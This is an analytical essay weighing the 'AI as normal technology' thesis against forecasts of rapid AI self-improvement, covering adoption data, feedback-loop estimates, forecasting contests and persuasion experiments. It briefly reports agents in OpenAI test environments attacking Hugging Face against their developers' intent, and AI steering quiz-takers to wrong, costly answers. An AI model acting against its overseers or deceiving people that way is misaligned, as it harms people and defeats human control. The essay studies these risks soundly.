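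Adoption of generative AI (AI that produces text, pictures or code) looks fast when measured by users but slower when measured by hours of use. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using it. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used generative AI rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to 25% more output per assisted hour. Personal computers also cost far more than chatbot accounts, so Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than computers did on some measures.

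The last stage can take decades, as it did when factories switched from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to machines that had to stand nearby. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had stood and gained little. The gains came when owners laid out the building around the production line, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor take this history from the economist Paul David, who found that electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened.

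Unlike the electric motor, AI can help with the reorganisation. A chatbot can draft a plan for a new office in a minute. But factory owners found better layouts by trying them out, and someone would still have to try the chatbot's plan to find out what was wrong with it.

### What "normal" means

In a later guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct readers who took "normal" to mean unimportant. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to have profound effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone. For example, few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

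They also do not mean that AI is about to stop improving. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, because they predict slow effects even from rapidly improving models. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis sounds almost tautological to people who share it. They claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Neither breakthroughs nor disappointments in AI can refute this thesis, but rapid change in hospitals or courts would count against it, which distinguishes it from the unfalsifiable belief in superintelligence that AgentMa complains about. However, they mix a prediction with a recommendation when they write in the guide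 that many of these limits are, and should be, external, because a law that governments ought to pass can't slow AI down until they pass it.

### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project argues in its 2025 reply that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor instead study the most cautious ones, such as hospitals. Its example is the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after its owner released an untested update on a large social network. The company briefly withdrew the chatbot, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

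The AI Futures Project also thinks that individuals now use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay for the software, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan with ChatGPT can just type it in. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A survey of government employees found that 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

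These figures have the same weakness as the 40% of adults, since a doctor who asked one question last year may count as a user. They also measure only the use of AI for advice. The doctor still decides, signs the prescription and answers for the result, so doctors are using AI without it having passed the safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But the AI Futures Project argues persuasively that working hours spent using AI are a poor measure of its importance. Its members suggest that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Media reports in 2025 suggested that something like this had happened with the Trump administration's tariffs, but the government denied it.

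Whether the boldest users of AI set the pace for others depends on who can stop them. The boldest companies did not set the pace in self-driving cars, an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Uber, with a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The more cautious Waymo came out ahead. But if a political campaign used AI recklessly and won, it would have no licence for a regulator to revoke, and its opponents would be under pressure to copy it.

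The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on adoption by AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces, not by most of the economy. The project notes that the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Evidence about hospitals and factories therefore cannot settle the dispute, which is partly about military use.

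### What firms report in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives that mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Their forecast is weaker evidence than their answers about the past, because executives are no better than anyone else at foreseeing a sudden change.

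Even fairly quick adoption would leave some time to adjust. Suppose 18% of firms use AI and eight months later 22% do. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. If growth instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, starting slowly and then speeding up, it would take a little over three. Either would be quick compared with electricity, but using AI for something is still far from relying on it for consequential decisions.

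Programming ought to be the easiest case for the AI Futures Project, because programmers adopted AI early and need little help to use it. Even there, faster coding need not bring an equal rise in finished software. In an invented example, writing code is 40% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it four times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before. Each release then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4, or 70%, of the original time, so the team can release about 43% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only about 67% more. Programmers would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to want it, much as a factory owner who installed a new motor still had the old factory layout.

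But an economy-wide average can hide abrupt changes. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, points to research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines. In each case, once the technology became worth adopting for a particular use, productivity in that use rose very quickly and then levelled off. National productivity can therefore rise slowly for decades while one trade after another changes within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that translators and copywriters have already lost many jobs to AI, and for those workers the change may not have been gradual.

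### When AI does the AI research

People who expect rapid change propose AI research as the main exception, because most of the barriers to diffusion are low there. The people who build the models are also their most skilled users, no regulator has to approve the use of AI to write training code, and researchers can check much of the work automatically. Recursive self-improvement would therefore not have to wait for other institutions. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, and that a company with AI researchers of similar quality could run thousands or millions of copies. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey in which all but two of 25 AI experts said that automating this research could lead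 to an intelligence explosion, though that doesn't show how likely they think one is.

How far such a loop goes depends mainly on one number. Suppose that an improvement of size 1 helps researchers to find a further improvement of size *r*, which helps them to find another of size *r*², and so on:

total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

An *r* of 0.5 doubles the original improvement, and an *r* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something lowers *r*. Just below 1, a small error in *r* can change the total a lot. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, doubles the total from 10 to 20 times the original improvement.

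Growth without a limit can still take time. If each round of improvement doubles ability and takes three months, ability grows sixteenfold in a year, which would be alarming but still finite. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter, with the first taking six months, the next three months and the next six weeks, so that infinitely many fit into one year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the time each round takes, called the generation time, as a neglected part of the theory. It shows that this kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any fixed date. A generation time near zero seems out of reach for now, because somebody has to run experiments and train each new model on physical chips.

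### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate *r* by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces (the return to research), how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much algorithmic progress adds to a model's capability. Algorithmic progress here means needing less computing power to train a model of the same ability. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seem to have roughly tripled every year.

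They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Based on past models, capability responds to algorithmic progress with a strength of about 6.5 on this scale. So *r* reaches 1 when one extra point on the index makes research 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so a step of that size would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

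The evidence suggests less than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The table applies the same formula to other possible gains.

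| Gain in research productivity over the 16 points | Implied r | Eventual size of an improvement of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 6.4 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | no limit |

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high. The figure is engineers' estimate of their own gain, and engineering is only part of research, which also needs experiments on expensive chips. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), judges that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula behind the table, that corresponds to a gain of between 1.3 and 1.6 times. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues can agree about the mechanism and still differ widely on how close it is to the threshold,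 because nobody has measured well how much AI helps researchers.

Other errors would mean the loop is stronger than it looks. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they list one estimate of tenfold. Using that in their formula and changing nothing else cuts the threshold from 15% to about 7%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If progress did not speed up enough to match that extra effort, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

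The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the estimate very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare how strongly AI feeds back into its own improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The paper shows that a system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid while the number is still well below 1. For example, rising spending on chips can produce years of fast improvement with hardly any help from AI.

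### What AI now does in the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic said it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite some of the company's figures. The code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but better research decisions would contribute directly to it. Naam notes that, in a chart Anthropic released, its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.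 He thinks they still need skilled people to set direction.

OpenAI's records suggest that full autonomy may be far off. According to Naam, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed twenty such steps and every one had to succeed, the models would finish it unaided only about 5% of the time. In real projects, an agent can notice a mistake and try again, but some steps are harder. On tasks of about 15 minutes, the success rate was roughly 80%. METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could manage three-hour tasks at the same rate on METR's own coding tests. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to infer research ability from a benchmark.

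Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That finding may already be out of date. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. A doubled pace would be a marked change, but it does not meet the definition in *When AI builds itself*, which is about AI working without people.

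Noahpinion quotes a METR report on Anthropic's progress that helps to interpret the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused a speed-up that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check the report properly because it relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. If both reports are right, the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the pace would now be 1.2. AI has then multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.4 if the loop has had time to run its course. The pace could therefore double with the loop well short of sustaining itself. If the loop has not run its course, *r* is higher.

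### What could hold the loop back

Computing power is the most obvious constraint, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. A million AI researchers could produce ideas faster than the available chips could test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examined how easily a laboratory can replace experiments with more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues regard its findings as inconclusive. The supply of chips has been doubling about every seven months, so this constraint would slow the loop without stopping it. Some algorithms also bring large gains only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so those gains have to wait until that much is available.

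If AI improves only some parts of a system, progress could speed up briefly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses 50 units of computing power and AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5. After that, the total barely falls until someone improves the other part. They expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, as in making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more to test.

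Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's speed. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at four-digit addition to outstanding results within about three years. Laboratories can check answers and give the models thousands of rounds of practice. An AI researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would also do roughly fifty times as much in a week. The argument is strong for the parts of research that resemble mathematics, where a proof takes little time or money to check. But testing whether a new design still works in a much larger model may take weeks and a great deal of money, and testing fifty times as many designs would cost fifty times as much.

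Data may be scarcer than chips or ideas. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect to get around this. AI systems would first automate software research, where they can generate practice problems and keep only those whose answers check out. They would then discover how to learn as efficiently as people do, which would let them learn most other work from a small amount of real experience. The second step is the doubtful one, because it needs an invention that nobody has made. But the AI Futures Project is right that learning efficiency need not stay at its present level. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive cannot inherently require two decades.

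Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even with AI at the centre of the work. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each further unit costs more than the last. These arguments are stronger against a sudden explosion than against years of rapid improvement.

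### From the laboratory to everyone else

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that they barely discussed recursive self-improvement because their case doesn't depend on it. However quickly a laboratory improves its models, a drug still needs trials on patients and a court still needs rules of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this difference in their model by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think progress in the narrow abilities is more likely to accelerate soon. Mathematics and software might then advance quickly while hospitals still wait for committees to approve changes. In that case, the AI Futures Project's forecast would be right about the laboratories and Narayanan and Kapoor's would be right about nearly everyone else, at least until a discovery from the narrow domain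 also worked in the broad one.

Slow diffusion would protect people well against dangers that come from ordinary use, but less well against dangers that begin inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in OpenAI's test environments, so the attack did not depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that setting a thousand agents to work on a task is already a kind of deployment. In that case, the controls they recommend have to apply inside the company, where much of the friction they describe is missing. The company has no cautious hospital directors to convince, and it would have to slow itself down even though it gains most from going faster.

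## Whether AI can outdo people who use AI

Slow diffusion gives less protection inside an AI company, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument that would apply there too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that AI is not more intelligent than people who use AI, in any useful sense of "intelligence". People who fear superintelligence usually compare AI with unaided humans, but the engineers who build a model can also use it, so in principle they can do whatever it can do.

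### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the single scale of intelligence that writers on superintelligence often use, which places humans above animals and AI far above humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species this way. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Knowledge and tools have enormously increased human power since prehistory, while human bodies and brains have hardly changed. People can now alter the climate, which would make them superintelligent by prehistoric standards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool that increases human power.

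Narayanan and Kapoor also separate power from capability, which is what a system can do. A chess program can be highly capable but have no power over anything except the game. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt this and rely on alignment instead.

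The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are ways to gain power. Someone can get rich by forecasting markets well or acquire an army by persuading soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor made their two most specific predictions about forecasting and persuasion, partly because people have such large hopes and fears about these abilities.

### Chess and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI far outperforms people at chess, and that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They attribute this to speed. They argue that most work doesn't need fast calculation, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

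In many other fields, they think, people are already close to a limit set by irreducible error, the error that remains because events are partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, shows what this means. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, then on average

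score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% can expect 0.22. No AI could beat the second forecaster by more than 0.01 on such questions.

But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Somebody who had read every local newspaper might put the candidate's chance at 90%, which lowers the best possible score to 0.09. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but nobody has found the equivalent limit for elections or wars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican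 newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that people have already extracted nearly all the useful information, which is much harder than showing that events are partly random.

### Supersized machines

The AI Futures Project's favourite reply is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). Published on 1 April, the paper offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning, since it might refer to height, weight or volume. Another is that people can always make themselves taller by standing on a chair or on each other's shoulders. A third is that a machine can never be larger than the same machine and a human together.

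The parody works well against the complaint that intelligence is undefined. People may disagree about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is. The AI Futures Project similarly says that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

It works less well against the argument about people and AI together. A person adds almost nothing to the size of a jumbo jet but may be flying it, and Narayanan and Kapoor care about who directs the machine's power. But they assume in their comparison that the AI cooperates. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not helping OpenAI's engineers. People facing a rebellious AI could use only the AI systems that still obeyed them, and those might be weaker.

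The AI Futures Project also accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level, since evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting. It says that people in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters who did better, and later methods of combining forecasts improved on individuals.

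Records can keep falling even when there is little room left for improvement. The men's 100-metre record fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, and hardly anyone expects a man to run it in eight. But that limit comes from human legs, and a motorcycle can easily go faster. Similarly, the limit on human forecasting will hold back AI only if it comes from how unpredictable events are. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may well be close to such a limit, so the dispute depends on measurements.

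### When the person adds nothing

A person with an AI system can always accept its answer, so the pair never has to do worse than the AI alone. This protects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who use it from counterexamples, but it also makes the comparison uninformative in some cases. In chess, for example, "people equipped with AI" keep up with AI alone only by copying its moves.

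The person can add something only by recognising when the AI is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so overruling the AI helps only if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Suppose the AI gets 90 questions out of 100 right, and the person overrules it on ten and is right on four of them. The pair then gets 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone.

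People can still control a system whose performance they cannot improve. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that somebody who must approve every AI decision tends either to approve them without checking or to lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns. Those may work, but where people cannot improve on the system's judgement, they would stay in charge only because they have authority over it.

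*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved human forecasts by 24–28%, and takes this as a sign that the human standard is rising. But the experiment doesn't show that people improve AI's forecasts. In chess, AI still helped human players long after they could no longer improve its play.

### The forecasting prediction

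In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They said this applied particularly to teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat trained forecasters, preferably in teams, by a clear margin on geopolitical questions.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and what Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

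That is an impressive result, but it doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and were not competing as teams. It reports places without scores, so we can't tell how far ahead the winner was. The field may also have been weaker than its size suggests. In the spring cup, 1,130 people took part, but *AI forecasting in 2026* counts only 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. The scoring rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. However, luck probably doesn't explain three of the top five places, and Preseen's AI had already come third in the spring.

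The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters more directly in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

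Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is relevant to a prediction about teams. Good Judgment also suspects that the leading AI systems may simply be following prediction markets, whose prices ForecastBench showed to participants.

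*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines this using the benchmark's data. Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better. Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters is hardly meaningful, because it is half the gap between the perfect forecaster and the one who said 60% in the election example, and the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, so copying alone can't explain why Cassi kept up with them.

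Teams of human forecasters have done better. Metaculus compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters, and the humans scored higher every time, though one lead could have been chance. The last of those quarters ended in June 2025, before the models behind this year's winners existed. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

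The prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. AI may have drawn level and stopped because the remaining error is irreducible, or it may be level only for a while before it pulls ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn, which should help show which explanation is right, especially if the superforecasters work in teams.

In *AI and Its Consequences*, one critic, Khoja, gives a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI will meaningfully outperform most trained humans who work without AI. This test is looser than Narayanan and Kapoor's because beating individual superforecasters would count, so AI could pass it even if their prediction about teams held.

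Traders' profits are weaker evidence than they appear. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme result among a very large number of attempts, and a person using AI achieved it.

Political decisions also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a government adopted a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these. An AI that predicts elections accurately could therefore still give a government poor advice about policy.

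### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The largest test of AI against skilled persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

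The table shows how many points each group of humans moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
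| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

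The tie partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that the AI had no special ability to find irresistible words. But they had treated speed as an advantage confined to a few tasks like chess, and here speed gave AI a clear lead in ordinary argument. Outside an experiment, nobody has to slow the AI down. A canvasser could catch up by pasting in the AI's messages, which the researchers prevented, but would then contribute little more than a chess player who copies a program's moves.

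The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers were recruited from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

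Even so, this does not refute the prediction, because somebody who gives a few pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want with the money. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly, so they cannot fairly be accused of changing the terms afterwards.

A different experiment comes closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and Salvi describe a quiz in which correct answers earned money. AI was better than human persuaders at steering people towards wrong answers, and those people earned less as a result. They did not knowingly choose to lose money, but neither do most victims of fraud, and a prediction that excluded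 deception would leave out much of what people fear. The harm was small, however, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with cash bonuses, not trained experts. The other study had expert opponents but no clear harm. Running the quiz with champion debaters as the human persuaders would test both parts of the prediction together.

The results might differ when the stakes are higher. When researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might make the effects last, but the experiments did not test that. The experiments also involved strangers who had agreed to join paid studies, and a friend or family doctor might be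 harder for an AI to beat.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their thesis came out before these results. Their closest thing to a reply is *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement with their opponents, which predicts that AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at routine work. This gap between tests and real work is a better defence against the persuasion results than against the Metaculus Cup results. Getting someone to give away a few pence in a paid study is very different from getting a guard to open a door, whereas the Metaculus Cup questions were about real events that had not yet happened.

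## Corporations, states and markets as precedents

If AI comes to outdo every individual expert, it will be doing what companies and markets already do. They routinely design airliners and supply cities with food, which no one person can do. They also outlive the people in them and pursue aims, such as profit, that few would choose as the purpose of human life. If people have lived with such systems for centuries, superhuman ability is less new than it looks, and the safeguards that work on corporations may work on AI.

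Some people conclude from this comparison that AI risk is overstated, because societies cope with corporations. Others think that corporations are the real danger and that AI distracts from them. A group of social scientists argues that AI is the same kind of thing as markets and bureaucracies and that researchers should study it that way.

### An argument that proves too much

To argue that the risk is overstated, Grace takes the usual argument for extinction from AI and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from human ones, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals. A company that cared only about revenue might be useful for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Since corporations can do far more than individuals, we would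 expect them to gradually take control of the future. Hardly anyone believes that corporations will end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument must be missing something.

Grace considers how corporations might differ from AI. People may be able to rein corporations in because corporations consist of people, are not clever enough, or do not pursue any goal consistently enough. She accepts that such a difference could rescue the argument about AI, but says the argument would then have to include it. AgentMa also asks people who say that AI is different to include the difference in their argument.

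This demand is fair but limited. The substitution shows that the argument for AI risk is incomplete, though its conclusion could still be true. Whether it is true depends on how AI differs from corporations.

### Corporations as the real danger

Quiet Babylon's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* describes a hypothetical AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. Once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and sets up a machine to press the button faster. The essay argues that corporations are already something like this AI. For a long time they made profits mainly by making things that improved people's lives, but profit and human welfare were never identical. The essay suggests that companies may then have found it easier to reshape the world to suit themselves.

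This explains the alignment problem well, because it shows how a measure that has tracked what people want for generations can stop doing so. But it is weak evidence that corporations have escaped control. It relies mostly on the influence of money in American politics, and the author admits to having put the thoughts together hastily.

In a BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they built their own companies that way. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his claim that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

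He may be right about the billionaires, but the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares his reasoning to arguing that because stars are the real fusion power plants, the future will never contain fusion power. Corporations and dangerous AI can both exist, and in practice they overlap, since companies build most of the powerful AI systems and decide how much to spend on making them safe.

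### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with institutions that compress more information than anyone could handle into something usable. A baker who sees the price of flour rise, for example, can use less without knowing that a harvest failed on another continent. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

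A summary can do great harm by leaving things out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble was building up. In their May 2026 essay *AI as social technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi apply the same point to AI. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it does worse in rare situations and may give no sign that it is in one. A welfare office that relied on such a model would probably make most of its mistakes with people whose lives are unusual, many of whom would find it hard to complain.

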